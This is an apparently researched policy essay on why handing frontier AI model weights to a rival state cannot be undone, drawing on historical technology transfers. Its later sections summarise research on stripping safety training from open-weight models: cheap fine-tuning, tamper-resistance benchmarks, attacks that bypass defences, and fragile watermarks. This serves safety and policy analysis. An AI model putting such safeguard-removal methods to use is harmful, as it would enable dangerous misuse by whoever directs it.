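# The irreversibility of handing frontier AI model weights to a rival state

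## What changes hands when a state gives another its model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model computes with. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computers can run the model. A state whose developers are ahead in AI (the leader) could therefore share its best model with a competing state (the rival) by sending it a copy of that file. It might do so in return for the rival's restraint in building its own systems, or as part of a wider settlement. More cautiously, the leader could answer the rival's queries from its own servers, or run a copy for the rival on machines that the leader controls. The leader could end either of these arrangements, but it could not take back a copy on the rival's own machines. This matters for safety because a leader can use some of its lead time to develop AI more slowly and carefully, and handing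 over its best model may shorten that lead.

### What the file contains

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because people can either use it through Moonshot's servers or download the weights. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores them at roughly four bits each, and Willison (2026) put the whole download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

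Each weight sets how strongly one small processing unit in the model acts on another. Training finds good values for the weights. The model makes a prediction about a piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is a little better. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights contain nearly all of what that money buys.

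The second stage, fine-tuning, is cheaper. Developers train the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A hospital supplier, for example, might use radiological images. Safety training happens at this stage. Developers reward the model for refusing requests such as help with a weapon, and penalise it for complying, until it usually refuses. This training adjusts the same numbers again, so any refusals K3 has learned are part of the download and are not stored separately where Moonshot could lock them.

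Running a trained model to produce output, called inference, needs far less hardware than training it. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each piece of text it processes. One user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, with every chip holding about 103 gigabytes of the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced that chip at about $32,000, so sixteen would cost roughly half a million dollars. A state that wanted to use the model across its ministries and laboratories would need to spend many times as much, but it would still avoid the expense of making the model.

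### What has to come with the weights, and what stays behind

The weights are a very long list of numbers without instructions. To use them, the recipient needs the architecture, the plan that fixes how many layers the model has and which numbers go where. Each of K3's 93 layers except one is divided into 896 sub-networks called experts, and 16 of them process each piece of text. The recipient also needs the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number from a fixed vocabulary (about 160,000 entries for K3). Training ties the weights to that numbering, so the model would produce gibberish with a different tokenizer. Finally, the recipient needs inference code, the software that loads the weights onto chips and does the arithmetic.

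None of this is a serious obstacle if the giver wants the transfer to work. Moonshot AI's download page gives commands of one or two lines for starting K3 with either vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs. The user with sixteen H200s found that one program failed on that hardware because of a memory bug, but the other worked. A state's engineers would run into similar problems and solve them.

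A state that hands over a model's weights usually keeps the means of making the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that most public releases of frontier weights leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The staff's know-how also stays behind, including which experiments failed, how to clean the data and what to do when a training run goes wrong. A recipient without these has the model but lacks its maker's method for building a successor.

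The giver decides what to hand over with the weights, and the K3 release shows how unclear the extent of a transfer can be. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot published the weights with a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure. The licence also covers "inference and training code", but a licence grants permissions and doesn't list what the company uploaded. Two states negotiating a transfer would have to agree item by item on what it includes.

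### Three forms of access

The ways of sharing a model differ in who holds the weights, who controls the machines and who can switch the model off. With application programming interface (API) access, the recipient sends queries to the provider's servers and receives outputs. In a hosted deployment, a copy of the model serves only the recipient but runs on machines the provider controls, and the recipient cannot copy the weights. In a weight transfer, the recipient gets a usable copy of the weights and runs the model on its own machines.

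| | Who holds the weights | Where the model runs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The provider | The provider's servers | The provider, or the provider's government |
| Hosted deployment | The provider | Machines the provider controls, sometimes on the recipient's soil | The provider; also the recipient, if it can cut the power |
| Weight transfer | Provider and recipient, a copy each | The recipient's own machines | For the recipient's copy, only the recipient |

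The last row differs from an ordinary handover of equipment because the leader keeps its own copy of the weights and can use it as before, but gives up exclusivity and control.

A state that hands over model weights also gives up protections that sit outside them. A provider that runs the model can filter requests and answers and watch for patterns of abuse. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a provider can monitor and rate-limit an API and block a user at any time, whereas a model on local hardware is hard or impossible to monitor. They list advantages for the user of a local model, which never changes without notice, doesn't depend on anyone else's servers and can be fine-tuned without restriction. A rival state would value these advantages too, as well as the fact that nobody abroad could read its queries.

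A state that hands over model weights can attach written conditions to them. The K3 licence, for example, requires larger companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model, but exempts purely internal use. Such terms work where a court can enforce them, but between rival states they are only promises.

### Why a leader would offer a rival anything

Most writing on sharing AI across borders is about development and fairness. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, add a geopolitical motive. A leading state may share to win cooperation, for example by making access depend on compliance with safety rules. They sort the options into development resources (data, computing power, talent, knowledge of training methods), access to AI systems, and money. They count both APIs and openly published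 models as access. That grouping is too coarse for a leading state worried about its safety margin, because the state can cut off an API but cannot take back a published model.

The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* applies the idea to competitors. The United States might, for example, give a competitor narrow models useful mainly for defence. In exchange, the competitor would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk AI development and to refrain from acts that would erode the American lead, such as stealing weights. With its lead secure, the United States could slow down for safety work and evaluation. The bargain makes sense only if the leader loses less of its lead by sharing the models than it keeps through the competitor's restraint.

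The essay separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing, such as financial aid or monitored use of a model, passes on gains from AI without much changing the relative power of giver and recipient. Power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance. The essay calls the distinction fuzzy. Irrevocability is part of the reason, since even a financial grant begins to look like power-sharing if it is very large and cannot be withdrawn. The essay counts unmonitored access to the strongest American models as power-sharing, so a transfer of frontier weights must count too. Such a transfer is serious because it both shifts power and cannot be reversed. The weights of a flood-forecasting model would be just as impossible to recall but would shift very little power.

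According to the essay, persuading a rival to make a large sacrifice, such as China giving up its most advanced AI development, may require sharing power as well as benefits, because a rival that had stopped its own programme would fear being left with nothing if the leader broke the deal. Access that the leader can cut off does little to calm that fear, which is one reason a rival may insist on getting the weights.

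Between giving nothing and giving everything the essay lists terms that a sharing state can adjust:

- whether the model is general or built for one narrow purpose
- how old it is, with one to three generations behind the best as a possible range
- how far fine-tuning and filters restrict its answers
- how closely the provider monitors use
- whether the provider can revoke access
- how fast the model runs and how many copies run at once
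- how much the provider discloses about the model's design and training
- whether computing power, data or algorithms come with it

The essay contrasts an API with weights to illustrate one term of sharing a model, revocability, but a weight transfer also settles several other terms. Monitoring ends, filters on the provider's servers no longer apply, and the recipient's own stock of chips determines how fast the model runs and how many copies can run. The leader controls only what it decides before sending the file: which generation to send, how general the model is, what final training it receives, and how much documentation and other help comes with it. The essay also recommends moving in small reversible steps where trust is low. A leader can do this with API access by widening or narrowing it in response to the rival's behavior. With weights, it can start with an old model and move to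 newer ones, but it can't take back any model it has sent.

### The request for Mythos

In a real case of this general kind, an employee of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic's representatives at a conference in Singapore in April 2026 and asked for access to the company's Claude Mythos model (Keegan, *China seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model*). Anthropic, a leading American developer, was letting only a short list of companies and government agencies use the model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic declined. Officials in Washington read the approach as a possible attempt to obtain the model for the Chinese government.

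Semafor wrote more bluntly that Anthropic had refused to give Beijing access. Both outlets were relaying the same New York Times story, and the more detailed account describes only an informal request by someone Washington inferred was linked to the Chinese government. The reports also mention access, not weights. The interest behind the request seems real. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, August 2026) describes Chinese officials as privately worried about a model that they could not get and that others might turn into an offensive cyber weapon.

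After President Trump's visit to China in mid-May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Agreeing to a dialogue fell short of offering models, and the US government's next step was to restrict access to them. In June, it told Anthropic to suspend use of its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, and by Keegan's account the company responded by turning both models off for all users worldwide, only days after releasing them.

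That episode shows that a leader providing only API access can still withdraw it. One instruction on a Friday night ended all outside use of two frontier models. If Beijing had given Moonshot a similar order after the K3 release, the company could have closed its API, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

No government in these episodes offered its rival a frontier model's weights. Officials could well keep such an offer quiet, so the public cases are weak evidence of what they may have discussed.

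### How far open-weight releases can stand in for a transfer

Most of the evidence about what recipients do with weights comes from open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes the file for anyone to download. This is because researchers can experiment only on models they can obtain, and they can freely strip a published model's safeguards, retrain it and measure the results. The technical position is also the same as after a transfer between states. The holder has the file on its own machines, and the developer can no longer observe or trace its use, as Tse and colleagues describe. Published models are also no longer far from the frontier. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE, the open-weight model K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. The gap was wider on HLE-Full, a reasoning and knowledge benchmark, where K3 scored 43.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3 without tools.

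The comparison is weaker when it comes to the recipient's resources. A hobbyist who downloads K3 may have nothing to run it on. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, and a rival state is about as well resourced as a recipient can be. If a university group with a few dozen chips can alter a model in some way, a state can do at least as much, but the group's failure would be little evidence that a state would fail too.

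A state that alone receives the weights has good reasons to guard them, since its advantage over third countries depends on their not having the same file, and it is unlikely to want its own criminals to have it. If its security holds, misuse by scattered individuals should be less of a worry than after a public release. But a public release lets outside researchers examine the model for flaws and study the altered versions that people choose to share. A leading state that gave its weights to one rival would see the rival's modifications only if its spies obtained them.

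Publication also affects relative power differently from a transfer, because it gives the same file to the leader's allies and companies and to every third country, whereas a transfer strengthens one competitor. An open release can therefore do more harm through misuse than a transfer, while shifting the balance between two particular states less than the model's capabilities would suggest.

Experience with open weights also comes from a selected group of models, because developers choose which ones to publish and presumably hold back those that worry them most. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos because it had quickly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. A rival bargaining for weights would be asking for a model of that kind.

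## Can a transfer of weights be undone?

To undo a transfer of model weights, the leader would need the recipient to destroy every copy of the weights and every model it had built from them. The leader would also need a way to verify that the recipient had done so.

Copying model weights is quick and easy. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A network line that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about 21 minutes. Many universities and companies have lines of that speed, so a state could have copies in several cities within an hour or two of delivery. It would probably want backups even if it intended to keep every promise.

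If relations sour and the recipient agrees to delete the model, inspectors can watch technicians wipe a particular set of drives, but they can't establish that no other drive holds a copy. Arms inspectors usually look for large things, such as missile silos and enrichment plants, while a terabyte of weights fits on a drive the size of a wallet, which can sit unplugged in a safe. An encrypted copy looks like random data. A search for the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, will miss any copy in which someone has changed a single number.

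Checking how the recipient uses its computers is somewhat more promising, because serving a frontier model to a whole government takes large data centres. But one user ran K3 on sixteen chips, and inspectors would also have to work out which model the chips were running.

Deleting the copy would not delete models derived from it. If the recipient fine-tunes the weights, it has a new file with different numbers. It can also merge the weights with those of another model, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the original's outputs. The distilled model contains none of the original numbers, so comparing the two files would not reveal the connection. The recipient would also keep whatever it had already gained from using the model, including any software and any knowledge of security flaws.

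A licence restricting how the recipient uses the weights doesn't help much either. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that such licences can be hard to enforce even on ordinary users. Enforcing one on a state is harder still, because the leader's courts have no power to search a foreign ministry's data centre, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The leader could impose sanctions, but the recipient would still have the weights.

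The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that developers cannot undo a public release of model weights. A hosting site can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA suggested, though, that legal takedowns might work better for very large models, because their users tend to rent commercial data centres. A state running the model in its own data centres would not be exposed to such takedowns.

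### Agreement in the open-weights dispute

In July 2026, American technology companies argued publicly over whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the release of K3 set off the dispute, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI abstained at first and then signed, but Anthropic did not sign.

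Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, although its signatories had good reason to play down these drawbacks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in reply that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

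They draw different conclusions. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably strong models, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more. He opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Their point of agreement also applies to a transfer to a single government.

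### Watermarks, fingerprints and locked hardware

Researchers have looked for ways to keep some control over weights after they leave the developer. One is a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words, that the owner can test for. A provider can add the pattern while the model generates text, but a recipient that runs the model itself could skip that step. The owner therefore has to build the pattern into the weights, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains. But one such method puts the watermark in a component that many open models lack, which makes it easy to find and remove.

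A fingerprint identifies the model itself. The developer might, for example, train it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes ways someone holding a stolen model might weaken its fingerprint, including fine-tuning, merging, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantization (storing them less precisely). Researchers have mainly tested fingerprints against fine-tuning, partly because people fine-tune models anyway to improve them.

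Fine-tuning weakens text watermarks. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 5% of unwatermarked text, the method in *OpenMarkX* detected 70% of watermarked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500 steps. The best competing methods detected 48% and 23%.

*OpenStamp* (2026) reports a similar decline in Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. Fine-tuning watermarked versions on web text for 2,500 steps weakened every watermark, although OpenStamp's own held up best. The run used about 60 million tokens, or pieces of text, while developers train large models on trillions. A state could continue fine-tuning for much longer.

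The most encouraging result for the owner comes from robotics. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a hidden mark in models that control robots. The researchers could still identify the mark with close to 100% confidence after retraining a marked model on different tasks and, in a separate test, after reducing its camera views from two to one. But these tests resemble a customer adapting a robot to a new job, and a state laboratory looking for the mark would be a harder test.

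Even a mark that nobody could remove would only identify the copy, and would give the leader no way to get the file back. It might discourage the recipient from passing the model on, because a leader that found the same mark in a third country would know where the file had come from. But the leader has to query a model or see its output to test for a mark, and a defence ministry is unlikely to allow either.

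A built-in expiry date wouldn't work, because running a model doesn't change its weights and the file cannot erase itself. A developer could train the model to fail when its input contains a secret phrase, but would then have to get that phrase into the recipient's systems. A recipient that discovered this could filter out the phrase or try to train the behaviour away.

A more serious proposal is to encrypt the weights and send them with special chips that hold the key, decrypt the weights internally and work only while the leader keeps renewing its permission. The recipient would have the file on its own soil but could not run it on other machines or alter it. This is a form of hosted deployment, because the recipient never holds a usable copy. The leader can end the arrangement unless the recipient breaks the chips' protection and extracts the weights, which would give it a permanent copy.

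### What fades and what lasts

The recipient keeps its copy permanently, but the copy becomes less valuable as better models appear. Suppose the recipient was a year behind when it received the leader's best model. Without the transfer, it would have had a model about that good a year later. After that year, the old copy adds little to the recipient's position, except through what the recipient did with it in the meantime.

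The danger of misuse may fade more slowly. A model that finds security flaws becomes less useful to attackers as software makers repair those flaws, but one that can help someone turn a virus into a weapon keeps that ability however good newer models become. Amodei worries that attackers could make such a weapon quickly from widely available materials, while defences would take years to build. A leader could therefore regain its advantage over the recipient and still face a biological threat from the model it had handed over.

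### The Nene engines

Britain's sale of jet engines to the Soviet Union shows that a transfer can have a large effect even if the technology soon goes out of date. A. R. W. Low, a junior minister, later told Parliament that the Soviet government asked in the spring of 1946 to buy Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent engines, along with the right to manufacture them (Hansard, 1953). Britain classed the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. It also withheld the engines for some months, but agreed to sell them that autumn under Soviet pressure.

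Hansard (1948) records that Rolls-Royce received permission to sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947. By Low's account, Britain delivered those 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents between December 1946 and January 1948, and banned further exports in March 1948.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Air Ministry reported that Rolls-Royce was confident of keeping "several steps ahead" of any country that bought an engine. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that Soviet copies might appear in as little as three to five years. The copies took about 18 months. Low said that the Soviets had a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter with a Nene engine by July 1948. By October 1949 the fighter had reached Soviet squadrons, and factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. The export ban stopped further sales after the first 55 engines, but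 it did not stop the Soviets from making copies.

The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* reports that Britain sold the engines on condition that the Soviets not use them for military purposes, though Low does not mention this condition in his account. If there was one, the Soviets ignored it.

Low estimated that Britain's lead in jet engines was about five years in 1946 and three years or less in 1949. His superior, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament that the sale had reduced the lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). Both men were Conservatives criticising a decision by the previous Labour government, and neither explained how he reached his figure.

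Labour members disputed the damage from the sale. George Wigg argued that the real secret was the "know-how" of making the engine, which a buyer could not get from the engine itself. Another member said that government experts had thought the Soviets could learn nothing new from it (Hansard, 1951). The physical evidence supports the critics of the sale. In the same exchange, an air minister reported that parts from captured MiG-15s were copies of the Nene, some developed to give more thrust. According to Smithsonian magazine, the American general Hoyt Vandenberg told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that the Soviet version was better than any jet engine the United States then had.

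The advantage didn't last. The Spectator (1953) reported that by May 1953 British manufacturers were already abandoning engines of the Nene's type. A year later the Soviets flew large bombers over Moscow with engines of a newer design, in which air passes straight through. These engines seemed far more powerful than the newest British equivalent, and Smithsonian magazine concludes that the Soviets had not needed Western engines to build them. But by then the Korean War was over, and MiG-15s with copied engines had outperformed most of the American aircraft they met in it. A model that a leader gives away may likewise matter most during the few years before it is obsolete.

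Britain planned to be more careful with its next engine, the Avon, which powered the Comet airliner. Under the proposed export terms, British technicians would do scheduled maintenance on British territory for the first 18 months. Spare engines abroad would stay in buildings that the British owned and supervised. Officials considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving the key to embassy staff. These terms resemble a hosted deployment, and American officials thought them inadequate.

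### Soviet nuclear aid to China

Soviet nuclear aid to China is a useful comparison because the supplier stopped partway through. In an agreement of 15 October 1957, Moscow promised to help China build a complete atomic industry, sell it equipment for enriching uranium, and supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) argues that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was rewarding Mao Zedong for supporting him in a Soviet power struggle.

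The goodwill did not last. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to have nuclear weapons. Soviet officials delayed sending the bomb model by asking China to build a secure storeroom for it and then saying the storeroom was not secure enough. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet specialists in China's nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

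This did serious damage. Moscow had promised help with 30 industrial projects, but only nine were complete by September 1960. Nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. On others, Chinese engineers often had to start again because they had not mastered the key technology.

But China kept a working research reactor, a cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles for experiments) and the completed plants. About 260 Chinese had received training and experience in nuclear engineering and design. In July 1959, soon after the Soviet letter, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told officials that China planned to develop a bomb in eight years. China tested one on 16 October 1964, a little over five years later. A Soviet diplomat who had served at the embassy later called the decision to withhold the bomb model a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the programme and left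 Moscow without leverage.

Historians disagree about how much the aid achieved. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without it. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the Soviets were guarded in what they shared, and rejects the Soviet claim that the aid saved China at least 15 years. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, re-examines the official Chinese view that incomplete Soviet support forced China to develop the bomb alone. There is good evidence that Moscow limited what it shared. Its specialists could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and Nie Rongzhen, who led China's weapons effort, complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment. If the aid mattered less than Shen and Xia think, then cutting it off also did China less harm.

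### Where the comparison with weights fails

A state that hands over weights has less chance to change its mind than either of these suppliers had. Moscow could stop with 21 projects unfinished because it was delivering plants, equipment and expertise over several years, whereas a complete set of weights can arrive in minutes. The supplying state can refuse to send the next AI model, as Moscow refused to send the bomb model, but the recipient can immediately use the one it has.

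Weights are also much easier to copy than engines. Soviet engineers had to make their own drawings of the Derwent and find a substitute for its heat-resistant alloy, and the combustion chambers of the early copies cracked. Britain had some time to develop better engines in the 18 months before the Nene copies appeared, but a leading state that gives away its weights gets no such delay.

In another respect, the older transfers were worse for the supplier, because they helped the recipient build successors. The Soviet Union learned to manufacture the Nene and then improved it. China gained trained people and much of an industry. Weights alone don't give a recipient the means to build a successor model. If it can't develop those means itself, its model will fall further behind each year.

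The recipient also needs chips to run the model, and a leader that supplies them can still cut off the supply. Amodei argues against selling powerful chips to China because China's own production is limited. If the recipient depended on imports, an embargo would limit how many copies of the model it could run at once and make failed machines harder to replace, but the chips it already had would keep running the model.

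## How easily can the recipient remove the safety training?

A recipient with its own copy of the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, which has cost a few hundred dollars in published tests. If the leader left dangerous knowledge out of the training data, adding it is harder, though easier for a state than for a small group. Retraining can also spoil the model's general character, even when the recipient only wanted to adapt the model to its own work.

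### Why refusals come off

Safety training mostly changes when a model shows an ability, and leaves in place the ability itself, which the model usually acquired in the first stage of training. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen usually still has what it learned from microbiology papers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath. Removing the safety training takes little further training because the model already has those abilities.

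*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. The researchers used harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and separately counted how often the models complied with openly dangerous requests. With safeguards in place, most models complied with fewer than 5% of these requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Knowledge scores barely changed, staying at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest.

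The researchers multiply accuracy by compliance to get a rough measure of how much dangerous help a model will give. A model with 85% accuracy and 5% compliance would score about 0.04, and the same model with 95% compliance would score about 0.81. They call the difference the safety gap. It widened with model size in both families they studied, because a larger model has more knowledge that its refusals keep from users. The measure is crude, since answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon, and a model may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. But the trend suggests that a leader would take a greater risk by handing over its largest model than a smaller one.

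Fine-tuning models to remove their safeguards typically lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second removal method, which needs no training, left the quality almost unchanged.

### What removal costs

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists this result with several others from that period, including one in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service, where the developer can at least detect and stop such misuse.

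Removing safety training seems to have stayed cheap as models improved. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, published in April 2026, found its dual-use abilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fine-tuning away its safeguards took less than $500 of computing. A machine-written summary, *Automated draft from LLL*, adds that one tester needed about ten hours to cut refusals from 100% to 5%, and that the model kept its core abilities. Both accounts are second-hand, but the figures fit the earlier results.

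OpenAI ran a better-funded test on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical experts and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, the researchers reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and its scores on general tests, such as a set of graduate-level science questions, held up.

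OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In the company's own tests, these versions performed worse overall than o3, one of its closed models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" danger level in either field. That conclusion helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights.

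The result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but the safety training failed almost completely. OpenAI was relying on the model's limited capabilities, which a leader that hands over a model like Mythos can't do.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive later changes to the weights. One simulates attacks during safety training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. Another arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also wrecks the model's general abilities.

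*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For every pairing of model and attack, it searched many settings for the most damaging one. An automated grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

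An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit matters because an attacker can easily produce a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Without the limit, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

Each of the 21 models had at least one weakness that let its harmfulness score rise above 0.74 with its abilities largely intact. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR, the most successful of the added defences, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the general test from roughly 0.45 to about 0.18, even before any attack.

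Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven published defences on three models. None held up against full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack, a short training run on mostly harmless data. In the best case, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could therefore keep a careless user from damaging the model, but a state that wanted to remove the refusals would use a stronger attack.

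Most of these models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93, so larger models have not yet been shown to be harder to tamper with.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got around two defences designed to withstand fine-tuning, without doing any fine-tuning. Across three sets of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the defence. These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as successful if any one of many variants of the attack worked. But ten well-chosen variants achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. The researchers' own improved defence reduced success rates by only 10% to 20%.

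The developer can't change the defence in the weights after handing them over, so the recipient can study it on its own machines, try one attack after another without anyone noticing, and keep whichever works best. That may be why defences have proved weaker than published claims suggested. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

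### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a refusal only exposes knowledge that the model already has, so a developer can try to keep the most dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to filter out documents related to biological threats, and in one version a small program also checked some of the flagged documents. The stricter version removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

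The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. On the hardest version of the biological test, in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers, they scored close to chance. The models still resisted when the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't bring the missing knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method meant to scramble a finished model's handling of dangerous topics.

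But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

Filtering the training data is also less effective at preventing harmful behaviour than at keeping a model from learning specific facts. In other teams' work, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

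OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering achieves little. The company cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training the model. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut, and found similar performance on biology. They took this to hint that an attacker would gain little by quickly adding biology text back, though they also list restoring the filtered documents as a way to improve the model's performance. The two studies are compatible, since a model can learn a great deal from the half that remains. A leader would have to filter thoroughly, and the model might lose some useful biology knowledge.

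### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering has another drawback. A leader would presumably want to keep the dangerous knowledge in its own copy, so it would have to train one model for itself and a filtered one for the recipient. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, called GRAM, that Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio have worked on. GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only part of the time or not at all. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

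In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switching each module on or off gives 16 possible versions from one training run. Deleting a module removed its knowledge about as well as filtering the training data would have, and the rest of the model worked nearly as well as before.

Removal was only partial. The researchers scored how well a model predicts a kind of text by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 matches that model 60% of the way through training. In a smaller test on children's stories, a typical removed topic still scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. Much of that score reflects general knowledge of language, which no filter would remove. In models from 50 million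 to 5 billion parameters, scores on removed topics fell as size increased.

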